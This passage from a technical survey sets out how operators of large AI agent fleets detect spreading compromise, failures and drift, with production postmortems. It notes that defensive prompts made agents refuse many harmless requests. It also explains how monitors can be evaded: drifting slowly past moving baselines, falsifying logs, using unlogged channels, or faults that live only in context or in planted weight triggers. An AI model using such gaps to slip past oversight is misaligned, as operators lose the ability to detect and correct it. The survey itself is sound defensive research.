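where sim measures how similar two agents' representations are. An agent that resembles few of the others gets a high score, and the system cuts its links in both directions. Miao and colleagues report that this carries over to new kinds of attack better than detectors that learn from labelled ones.

The score has the same weakness as the robot swarms, which accepted a fault as normal once enough robots had it. Suppose three of eight agents are compromised. Agents on the same side have a similarity of 0.9, agents on opposite sides 0.1, and each agent has a similarity of 1 with itself. The compromised agents then score −0.41 and the healthy ones −0.61, and the higher score correctly marks the compromised agents as more anomalous. If the compromise spreads to two more agents, the scores swap and the three remaining healthy agents look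 more anomalous, so a detector of this kind has to act before most agents are compromised.

### Telling the originator from the agents it misled

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *INFA-Guard* that a defence should treat an attacking agent differently from the agents it misleads, even though they may all give the same wrong answer. They call an agent infected if the attacker does not control it directly and it resisted the attack at first but gave in during a later round. In one experiment, they compared a defence against attackers alone with a defence against both attackers and infected agents. Leaving the infected agents in place raised the attack's success after three rounds by 11% for poisoned memories and 30% for attacks through tools, because those agents kept spreading the false information.

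INFA-Guard tracks how each agent changes, using its latest reply, the difference from its previous reply, and the average over all rounds so far. An attacker is likely to push the same answer from the beginning, whereas an infected agent switches at some point. The detector estimates each agent's probability of being an attacker and its probability of being infected, and uses different parts of its network for early and late rounds.

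It also uses the fact that an infection has to come from somewhere. During training, an agent that looks infected incurs a penalty of

P(infected) × (1 − A)² × (1 − B)²

where A is the highest probability that any neighbour is an attacker, and B is the highest probability that any neighbour is infected. If an agent has a 90% probability of infection but A is only 0.1 and B is 0.2, the penalty is about 0.47. If one neighbour is probably an attacker, with A at 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.02. The detector thus learns to avoid diagnosing infections with no plausible source, which would often be false positives. The rule fits agents that communicate only by message. In a fleet with shared files, an infected copy may have no suspicious neighbour at all.

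After the diagnosis, the system replaces each attacker with a duplicate of the agent least likely to be an attacker. A language model edits the harmful content out of the infected agents' replies, which preserves their work so far. Duplication could spread an infection that the detector missed, because the duplicate includes the original agent's memory.

### Tracing the path back

A compromised agent may send a harmful message long before anyone notices the result. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, therefore built a graph with a separate point for every agent in every round. Lines connect an agent to itself in the next round and to any agent that used its message. The search then works backwards and forwards through this record:

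1. A small, fast network scores every point from the agent's reply alone, and the three most suspicious points become starting places.
2. From each starting place, a trained language model called the inspector looks at the neighbouring points, including the messages, memories and tool results behind each reply. It adds one point at a time to a suspicious region until it decides to stop.
3. Another model checks each point in the region and decides whether it is harmful. If it is, the model also decides whether the harm came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.
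4. Harmful points with no harmful point before them count as sources.
5. The system repairs the sources, for example by cleaning a memory, and then reruns everything that depended on them.

In one PropGuard case, eight agents answered a question about logical fallacies. Three attackers argued for a wrong answer, and the five honest agents began with the right one, but after discussion all eight agreed on the wrong answer. PropGuard started its search from three agents that were all attackers, so the search was short. In a second case, with poisoned memories, it started from three honest agents that the attackers had misled. The inspector still traced its way back to every attacker, but it also accused one honest agent. In both cases the group gave the right answer after the repair.

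Yan and colleagues compared the methods on groups of randomly connected GPT-4o-mini agents. The figures are the percentages of agents the attack had compromised after three rounds.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 44.7 | 27.3 | 28.7 | 18.3 |
| Misleading prompts, general knowledge | 44.3 | 18.7 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
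| Misleading prompts, mathematics | 26.7 | 26.0 | 21.7 | 6.0 |
| Harmful instructions through tools | 48.3 | 25.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| Poisoned memories | 45.7 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 7.7 |

All three methods reduce the spread, but the figures depend a lot on who runs the test. INFA-Guard cut the success rate of tool attacks to 2.1% in Zhou and colleagues' own experiments, compared with 17.7% here. Each team's method does best in its own comparison. The tests are also small, probably with about 60 tasks per setting, since the task-level scores are all multiples of one-sixtieth.

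The choice of model also matters. With no defence in place, false arguments about common-sense questions misled a much larger Qwen3 model more often than GPT-4o-mini (79.3% versus 59.3%). Attacks through tools succeeded far less often against the Qwen3 model (14.3% versus 67.5%).

Yan and colleagues also removed parts of PropGuard one at a time. When the inspector could see only the agents' replies, the success rate of tool attacks rose from 7.3% to 23.0%, and that of memory attacks rose from 7.7% to 25.7%. An operator who wants to trace an attack therefore needs to keep the messages, memories and tool results as well as the output. Cutting suspected agents' links also blocks useful information. When the system did this instead of repairing the source and rerunning what followed, the share of tasks the group got right under tool attacks fell from 96.7% to 86.7%.

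These studies mainly report how far an attack got, which reveals little about how many healthy agents the defence wrongly cut off or rewrote. Yan and colleagues did check the accused agents against the true sources. They describe the share of sources found as consistently high and the overall match as reasonable, so their method may also accuse some honest agents. Comparing attack success rates across studies can also mislead. Yang and colleagues found 13 evaluations that calculated such a rate, but these counted different events, such as a compromised agent in one study and a failed run in another.

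### From eight agents to ten thousand

Three attackers among eight agents is a very high share. In a fleet of 10,000, an operator might want to find ten compromised copies, or 0.1%. Suppose a detector finds every compromised agent and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. In the group of eight, it would flag the three attackers and an average of 0.25 healthy agents, so 92% of its alarms would be correct. In the fleet, it would flag the ten compromised copies and about 500 healthy ones, so only 2% of its alarms would be correct. The operator would need a second, more intensive check before isolating any agent, and the time spent on that check counts towards T.

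BlindGuard's calculations are manageable for 10,000 copies because one comparison per copy is enough. Its formula seems to require comparing every pair of agents, which would take about 50 million comparisons, but once every representation has the same length, an agent's average similarity to all agents equals its similarity to their average. PropGuard's search could be harder to scale up. With eight agents, three starting places were enough, and trying up to five brought little further gain. But an attack on a fleet might begin with a web page that dozens of copies read independently, and each of those copies would be a separate source.

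Some evidence suggests that the methods work on larger groups. *G-Safeguard* carried over to them without retraining, and PropGuard's results stayed stable when Yan and colleagues added agents. But the research largely omits the conditions of a real fleet, which starts and retires copies all the time. Of the 44 evaluation studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 42 kept the same agents from start to finish, and the other two allowed agents to start only a limited number of others.

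### Finding the agent and step behind a failure

Many failures have no attacker, so there may be no planted text to trace. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how to find the cause of such failures from the log. They define the decisive step as the earliest one where correcting a single action would have turned the failure into a success, and the responsible agent as the one that acted at that step.

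The responsible agent under this definition is sometimes not the obvious one. In one example, a user asked how much money someone could earn by collecting bottles, based on prices from Wikipedia. A recycling expert tried for several steps to find the prices and failed. A validation expert then used an assumed price, and the group delivered a wrong answer. The validation expert is the responsible agent, although the recycling expert's trouble came first and is easier to spot.

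AgentLocate has a language model read the log and name an agent and a step. Three evaluators with different prompts then examine the same log and give their own verdicts, each with a confidence score. The system adds up the confidence scores for each verdict and picks the one with the highest total. It uses these results and the evaluators' reasons to retrain the first model, which then works without the evaluators.

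The main test used a collection of failure logs called Who&When. On short logs, which averaged about nine steps, a small Qwen model trained in this way identified the right agent 69% of the time and the exact step 38% of the time. The best earlier methods with the same model reached 45% and 19%. On long logs of about 50 steps, the trained model identified the agent 62.5% of the time and the step 16.7% of the time. The short-log results are all multiples of 1/42, so a single case changes them by more than two percentage points.

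These rates are high enough to help someone debug a system but too low for automatic quarantine. If an operator removed whichever agent the method identified, about three in ten removals would hit the wrong one, even on short logs. Agents that check results or fetch web pages were among those most often wrongly blamed, because earlier mistakes first become visible in their output. Removing them would take out the agents most likely to expose a problem. The method also relies on accurate logs, but a compromised agent can write a misleading account of what it did.

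Shah and Kathrotia propose that software that runs around the model and that the agent cannot alter should log each movement of information between the outside world, the agent's context and its memory. Each entry includes the source of the information and how far to trust it, and hashes link the entries into a chain, as in PeerReview. An operator who finds a harmful memory can trace it to the web page or message it came from. In tests on 240 runs with deliberately introduced faults, these records revealed causes that did not appear in ordinary logs of tool calls. The records must cover every channel, because the chain will have a gap if the agent finds one that isn't logged.

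### Catching a failure during the run

Tracing a failure does little to reduce T if the run has already ended. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) used 2,823 single-agent runs to test monitors that check every step as it happens. The failures did not spread between agents, but faster detection within a run would leave less time for spread.

One monitor learned from healthy runs what the next step usually looks like and raised an alarm when the differences built up. It took less than a thousandth of a second per step. Dubey compared it with simple programs that recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results and confirmed that it had made all the required calls. On the same runs, the two kinds of check did as follows:

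| Method | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor trained on healthy runs | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Recalculating the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculating the total and checking for missing calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey had written the programs after looking at failures from these runs, so the fair test was on 120 new runs. In that test, the full set of programs caught 93% of failures and had no false positives among 64 healthy runs. A result of 0 in 63 or 64 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 5%, which would mean wrongly flagging up to 500 healthy copies in a fleet of 10,000. There is stronger evidence of a low false-positive rate for another program, which checks whether a tool's result has a form that the tool could have produced. It had no false positives in 1,825 healthy runs, and it flagged 46% of the runs with corrupted tool results,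 nearly always within one step of the corruption. None of these programs can recognise a wrong number that looks plausible and comes from the tool itself.

The learned monitor did not transfer between models. When Dubey calibrated it on a Qwen model and used it on a Llama model, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and did little better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones. Recalibrating it on the Llama model fixed most of this. For a fleet built on one model, a single calibration might work for all copies that do the same work, but the operator would need to recalibrate after changing the model, the tools or how randomly the model samples its answers.

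Dubey then tried to repair 55 failed runs by returning each to the last step where it had gathered facts and continuing from there. Retrying alone fixed 16% of them. Also telling the agent which check had failed raised this to 45%, and raised the success rate over all 120 runs in that test from 52% to 73%. Adding the correct values did not help further. Retrying was useless when a tool was broken, because the agent got the same bad result again.

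### When suspicious agents stop cooperating

Another way to slow the spread is to make each agent harder to persuade. Peigné and colleagues tried four ways of doing this in their simulated laboratory. Two added instructions to every agent's system prompt, either to watch for suspicious messages (passive) or to watch for them and warn colleagues (active). The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of having once received a malicious request in an unrelated situation. In the passive version the agent remembered refusing, and in the active version it also remembered warning the others.

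They then tested whether the agents would still accept requests that were unusual but harmless. The results are averages over the five models:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

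The instructions made the laboratory safer but the agents much less helpful. With active instructions, one version of GPT-4o became perfectly safe in these runs, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. Refusals compound when agents depend on each other. A job that needs three harmless requests in a row would have them all accepted 66% of the time without a defence and 14% of the time with passive instructions, assuming each answer is independent.

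The vaccines did not have this drawback, so the trade-off depends on the method. An example of a refusal may show an agent what a malicious request looks like, while a general warning may make it suspicious of anything unusual. The effects also varied between models. Instructions made GPT-3.5 less safe, and the passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o-mini. An operator would have to test a defence on the model in use and measure cooperation as well as safety.

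The experiment tested only simple attacks, using 12 different messages that all aimed at the same explosion. The researchers measured cooperation roughly, by whether agents accepted odd requests, and did not check whether the agents finished their research any faster or better. They also did not test whether a vaccine lasts. The vaccine is the first entry in an agent's memory, and a copy that works for days may have to compress its early context. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such compression kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. A long-running copy might therefore lose its vaccine unless the operator keeps it outside the part of the context that the software compresses.

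## Statistical tests for degraded and drifted copies

A degraded or drifted copy may never send a suspicious message. An operator can look for one by comparing each copy with a reference, such as the original weights running on trusted hardware. Healthy copies also differ slightly from the reference, so the test has to distinguish a fault from ordinary variation.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

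Some of the variation in outputs is deliberate, because the serving software draws each token at random. An operator can turn off this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token, but the outputs still vary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt across 1,000 runs at temperature zero.

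The differences begin with rounding. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A copy's answer to the same prompt can vary slightly with how busy the server is, mainly because the size of the batch, the group of requests processed together, changes. The kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, split up their sums differently for large and small batches. A common earlier explanation was that a chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time.

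Such a small difference usually has no effect, but it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens a copy picks, and everything the copy writes afterwards depends on that token. If the token affects which tool an agent calls, two healthy copies with the same task may soon be doing quite different things. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also change the responses, and that the problem is worst in reasoning models.

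### Comparing samples of answers

Because answers to the same prompt can vary, a tester can compare samples of answers instead of single ones. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the reference and from the system under test, then checks whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

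Their preferred statistic counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token. For each prompt, the tester calculates

D = (average matches within the reference set) + (average matches within the test set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long, and two answers from the same set match in 12 positions on average, while two from different sets match in 9. D is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, whereas it would be close to 0 if both sets came from the same distribution. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sets differ.

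Gao and colleagues compared models using 25 prompts, with about ten answers per prompt, or 250 answers from each model. With a 5% false-positive rate, the test detected hidden watermarks and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory) at a median rate of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It easily detected when one model had been swapped for another, unless both came from the Llama family, in which case the detection rate could fall to about 75%. The test also detected fine-tuning (further training) on code more than half the time, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia.

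In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints (addresses where companies serve a model) for four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

### Tracking token probabilities

A token reveals only which option won the draw, while the probabilities behind it contain much more information. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the top candidates. They repeat this ten times for the reference and ten times for the system under test. The statistic is

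S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability in the reference − mean log probability in the test|

Shuffling the 20 results shows how large S would be by chance, as in the previous test.

The researchers compared the methods on 290 altered versions of five open models. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that an altered model gets a higher test value than an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probability tracking scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing. Probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it had more trouble with LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less.

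Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of these, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Because the method reads the probabilities before sampling, it would miss a fault in the sampling step.

Many services do not reveal probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed B3IT, which needs only the first token of each answer. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied:

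1. The tester sends many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer.
2. The tester sends each of these prompts 50 more times to record how often each answer appears.
3. At each later check, the tester sends five of the prompts three times each and compares the answers with the record.

A tiny change in the model usually breaks the tie between answers, so the same answer appears every time. B3IT reached an AUC of about 0.9 with only 15 tokens per check. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 live endpoints. For one of them, the provider directly confirmed in its public log that a different Mistral model had replaced the original.

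A fleet operator can use either method to check servers, but would need a separate reference for each type of chip. Otherwise, a healthy server whose chip rounds differently could appear to be running a changed model.

### Recomputing a sample of the output

The tests described so far use special prompts, so they would miss a fault that affects only ordinary work. An operator with access to the weights can instead take text that a copy has already written and run it through a trusted machine. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this is three to five times faster than generating the text, because the machine can process all the tokens at once.

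Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For every 32 new tokens, the original server saves the 128 largest values from the last layer in a compressed record of 258 bytes. The trusted machine recomputes them. Chips store each value as a mantissa (its digits) and an exponent (its scale), and the check fails in any of these cases:

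- More than 38 of the 128 exponents differ.
- The mantissas differ by more than 10 units on average, counting only values whose exponents match.
- The median difference between those mantissas is more than 8 units.

Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Swapping the model produced at least 125, and adding a system prompt telling it to praise tacos produced at least 67. The method separated all honest and altered runs in the main tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after studying errors from these experiments. They expect 8-bit precision and slight fine-tuning to be harder to detect.

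TOPLOC does not check how the server chose its tokens. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the correct model afterwards and submit valid activations. Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by using the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Many servers pick a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total. With the same seed, the trusted machine can generate the same noise. It then calculates, for each token,

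δ = (highest total on the trusted machine) − (trusted machine's total for the token the copy wrote)

Suppose three tokens have totals of 5.1, 5.3 and 3.2 on the trusted machine. δ is the gap between the highest total and the total of the token the copy wrote. If the copy wrote the second token, δ is 0. If it wrote the first, δ is 0.2, which could be a rounding difference. If it wrote the third, δ is 2.1, which is much more suspicious. The tester caps extreme values and averages δ over many tokens. In healthy runs, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

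Quantisation to 4 bits was almost perfectly detectable after 300 tokens. Detecting lower precision in the model's stored record of earlier text took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method also detected a wrong temperature (1.1 instead of 1.0) and a simulated bug that picked 1% of tokens without regard to their probabilities. But for one of the three models, it missed the smallest of these changes when the honest comparison runs came from several kinds of chip. Matching the trusted machine to the server's hardware and software fixed this.

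Karvonen and colleagues also built a version that compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation. Like TOPLOC, it does not check the random draw.

| Method | Size of one test | Changes it detects well | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About 250 answers of up to 50 tokens | Swapped models, 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation | 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers |
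| Probability tracking | 10 answers of one token | Very small changes to the weights | LoRA, faults in the random draw |
| B3IT | 15 answers of one token | Very small changes to the weights | Models without tied tokens |
| TOPLOC | 128 activations per 32 tokens | Swapped models, altered system prompts | 8-bit precision, faults in the random draw |
| Token-DiFR | 300 to 10,000 tokens | Quantisation, wrong seeds, altered sampling | Small changes on mixed hardware |

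Recomputation is affordable because the operator only needs a sample. Checking 5,000 tokens a day from each of 10,000 copies would mean 50 million tokens a day, or about $150 at $3 per million. The trusted machine would also have to read the context before those tokens, which could cost much more for agents with long histories.

### What reproducible inference changes

If a healthy server always gave identical results, one mismatch would show that something had changed. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab proposed rewriting the kernels so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 repeated runs then gave identical outputs, at an overhead of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

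The slowdown can be greater when only a few requests need reproducible results. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single such request forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. *LLM-42* instead generates text the fast way, checks it and redoes any part that differs from the reproducible result. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) keep the shape of the batch constant, so that ordinary kernels add numbers in the same order each time.

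The special modes do not always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested those of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, by changing the batch size, processing prompts in pieces and reusing stored results. Three of the four set-ups matched in every comparison on a Llama model, but all four had mismatches of every kind on a Gemma model. They then built their own system, Vosti, and formally proved that such changes cannot affect its output, given certain assumptions about the compiler and other software. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but was slower than the ordinary modes of both programs.

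Reproducible inference would make the replay method from PeerReview practical for a fleet, as long as the copy's original run also used reproducible inference. Replay would still need a reference, because a server with the wrong weights can give the same wrong answer every time. Different types of chip can also still give different outputs, so Karvonen and colleagues expect mixed fleets to still need statistical tests.

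### Watching one copy over time

A single test may miss a small change that becomes obvious over several days. The usual way to add up weak evidence is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. After each new measurement x, the operator updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + x − μ − k)

Here μ is the healthy average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the size of the smallest shift worth detecting. The total rises when measurements are above μ + k and otherwise falls back towards zero. An alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold h.

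Suppose a healthy programming agent skips 4% of its tests on an average day, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The operator sets k to 1 and h to 10.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests skipped (%) | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The alarm goes off on day 9. A rule that tested each day separately, with a threshold of three standard deviations above the average (10%), would never have triggered.

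If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, these settings detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 10 days on average, compared with 44 days for the simpler rule. A healthy copy causes a false alarm about once in 940 days, so a fleet of 10,000 healthy copies would produce about 11 a day. Doubling h to 20 would reduce this to one every two weeks for the whole fleet, but detection would take about 20 days.

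### Drift and moving baselines

CUSUM needs an average from healthy behaviour, but an agent's behaviour may change for good reasons as it learns or its work changes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated group of five agents built on GPT-4o-mini. The agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, and the right answers to ten of them changed over time.

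A monitor with a fixed baseline raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned new answers. A monitor with a moving baseline, the group's last 200 steps, mostly avoided them. One agent was then made to start giving a planted phrase in place of real answers. The moving-baseline monitor caught the change when it took 10 steps but largely missed it when it took 800. The other agents' accuracy fell slowly and stayed low.

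A moving baseline can miss slow drift because the baseline moves with the copy. Suppose a copy drifts by 0.004 standard deviations per step. The average of its last 200 steps is about 0.4 standard deviations behind, far below an alarm limit of 3. After 2,500 steps, the copy has moved by ten standard deviations without ever looking unusual. CUSUM with the same moving baseline would probably detect this drift, but would be unlikely to detect one ten times slower. Helm and colleagues prove under certain assumptions that a sufficiently slow attacker can always evade a moving baseline. They suspect that every monitor either has this weakness or raises false alarms when a copy learns legitimately.

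These results come entirely from simulations. In the 100 repetitions of each condition, a simple function replaced the language model. The monitor tracked the group as a whole, so it could not identify the agent responsible.

A fleet operator could also compare an old copy with a fresh one, giving both the same question and current facts but withholding the old copy's notes from the fresh one. This would reveal slow drift that a moving baseline had absorbed. Someone would still have to decide whether the old copy had learned something useful or picked up a bad habit.

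Other researchers measure drift from a model's internal activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues prompted models to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to avoid it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases defines a direction, and a new activation's position along it gives a score for the trait. Lu and colleagues used a similar method in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) to measure how far a model had moved from its usual character as an assistant. Three open models stayed close to that character when helping with programming, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. A language model played the user in the second study's long conversations, and neither study tested agents that had worked for days.

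*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) deals more directly with long runs. It proposes an index of twelve measures, including how consistent an agent's answers are and how it uses tools. Its estimates of the damage from drift come from simulation and theory, so they do not measure how often working agents drift.

### False positives in a fleet of 10,000

Detectors of spreading compromise would raise mostly false alarms in a large fleet, and so would even a more accurate test. Suppose 10 of 10,000 copies are faulty, and a test catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of healthy copies. On average, it flags 9.9 faulty copies and 99.9 healthy ones, so only about 9% of the flagged copies are faulty.

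Running a second test with the same accuracy on the flagged copies would greatly increase the share that are faulty, if its errors were independent of the first test's. On average, it would flag 9.8 faulty copies and 1 healthy one, so about 91% of the copies that failed both tests would be faulty. The benefit shrinks quickly if some healthy copies always fail.

| Share of first-round false positives that always fail again | Healthy copies that fail both tests | Share of copies failing both that are faulty |
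|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 91% |
| 10% | 11 | 47% |
| 50% | 50 | 16% |

Repeated tests are hard to make independent because the cause of a false positive often persists. A healthy copy may run on a type of chip missing from the reference data, or it may have an unusual job, and rerunning the test would then give the same wrong result. Karvonen and colleagues found that one honest set-up, which used Hugging Face's software, differed from the reference about as much as one of the faults they had deliberately introduced. A test that treated that difference as a fault would keep flagging every copy on that software.

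The second test should therefore use different evidence. If a copy's answers look odd, the operator can recompute some of its output on matching hardware. Moving the copy to another server also helps, because the odd answers should stop if the hardware was at fault and continue if the problem is in the context or memory.

Frequent testing requires a much lower false-positive rate. Testing 10,000 copies every hour means 240,000 tests a day, so limiting false alarms to one a day requires a rate of 1 in 240,000. Probability tracking with ten answers from each side cannot reach this rate by shuffling alone. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 answers into two groups of ten, and swapping the groups does not change the statistic, so the lowest possible false-positive rate is 1 in 92,378. Eleven answers from each side would be enough in principle. Where many copies share a server, testing servers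 instead of copies would also help by reducing the number of tests.

### Faulty copies that pass

A copy that has gone wrong only because of its context will pass these tests. Sending the letter "x" to the copy's server in a new session does not include the text that misled it. Recomputation has the same gap as replay in PeerReview, because the trusted machine reads the same malicious text or misleading notes and produces the same tokens.

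TOPLOC caught the altered system prompts only because the trusted machine used the original ones. An operator who knows what the system prompt should be can compare it directly with the one in the log. Web pages and messages from other agents have no approved version to compare against.

These tests also miss a trigger planted in the original weights, because the trusted machine has it too. If a copy is behaving strangely, a pass still makes a server fault a less likely cause, so the operator can concentrate on what the copy has read and stored.

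## Records of faulty chips and servers in production

Several operators have published accounts of searching for faulty machines, and a few have also published how many of their chips turn out to be defective. An operator starts with complaints, crashes or odd results and has to work out whether anything is broken at all, whereas researchers who evaluate a detector usually know which machines are faulty because they created the faults themselves.

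### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 describes three separate faults that made some of Claude's answers worse that summer. One was the routing error that sent ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long contexts. The other two affected token selection on Google's TPU chips.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | From September 4 | Sonnet 4 |
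| Wrong setting on TPU servers | August 25 | September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Error in finding the most probable tokens | August 26 | September 4 to 12 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A question in English might get an answer with a Thai word in the middle, and a program might contain an obvious syntax error. These errors are easy to test for once someone has seen them, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters.

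The third fault was much harder to diagnose. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Claude is too large for one chip, so tens of chips or more work together to find the most probable tokens. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug. That bug was in a shortcut for finding the top tokens, which could return entirely the wrong ones with certain combinations of batch size and model configuration. The engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the August change there too, as a precaution.

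### Why the search took a month

Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of a load-balancing change that made the routing error worse. The engineers did not connect the two at first, because such changes are routine. The first fix came 30 days after the routing error began.

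Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and averaging over all servers made a small fault very hard to detect. Suppose healthy servers get 80% of test tasks right, misconfigured ones get 60%, and 0.8% of tasks go to the misconfigured ones. The overall score falls by only 0.16 percentage points. Detecting that drop reliably would take about a million tasks before the change and another million after it. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take about 80 tasks on each. The difficulty is knowing which servers to compare, so an operator needs to record which server produced each answer.

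About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, although the error affected less than 1% of requests at first. A rare fault can reach many people when each of them sends many requests. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. An agent that makes hundreds of requests during one job could spend the whole job on a bad server. Sticky routing can also help an operator who looks at sessions individually, because one consistently poor session is easier to spot than a hundred sessions with one poor answer each.

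Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not reported. A company that uses agents for its own work will often have fuller access to their logs.

### Complaints with several causes

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the team first changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. They also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) to reduce the number of possible causes. Soon they were sorting through over 100 reports a day.

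The team tested each type of hardware and found slightly worse results on some older machines. A statistical model of user retention gave some support to this, and the team removed those machines. They also found a bug that made the agent switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. But they found no single large cause. Part of the decline came from longer sessions, because Codex became less accurate each time it summarised its context and started again from the summary, and more and more sessions were doing this. Starting a new session would have helped those users, but replacing a chip would not.

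The later faults in Claude Code were just as varied. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes one of them to a deliberate change. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality on most tasks, but users found the agent less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7. The bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed over a week to confirm the cause.

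Each deletion caused by that bug also forced the servers to reprocess text that they would normally have kept in a cache. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. A program could have detected the sudden rise in reprocessed text much more easily than the agent's apparent forgetfulness.

Anthropic says that users made it possible to find these problems by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples. Complaints were slow and confusing evidence in all these cases, but they covered real work that the companies' tests did not. A fleet that hands its results to other programs has no users to complain, so its operator would need a substitute, such as counting how often later steps reject or redo a copy's work.

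### One bad computer among many crashes

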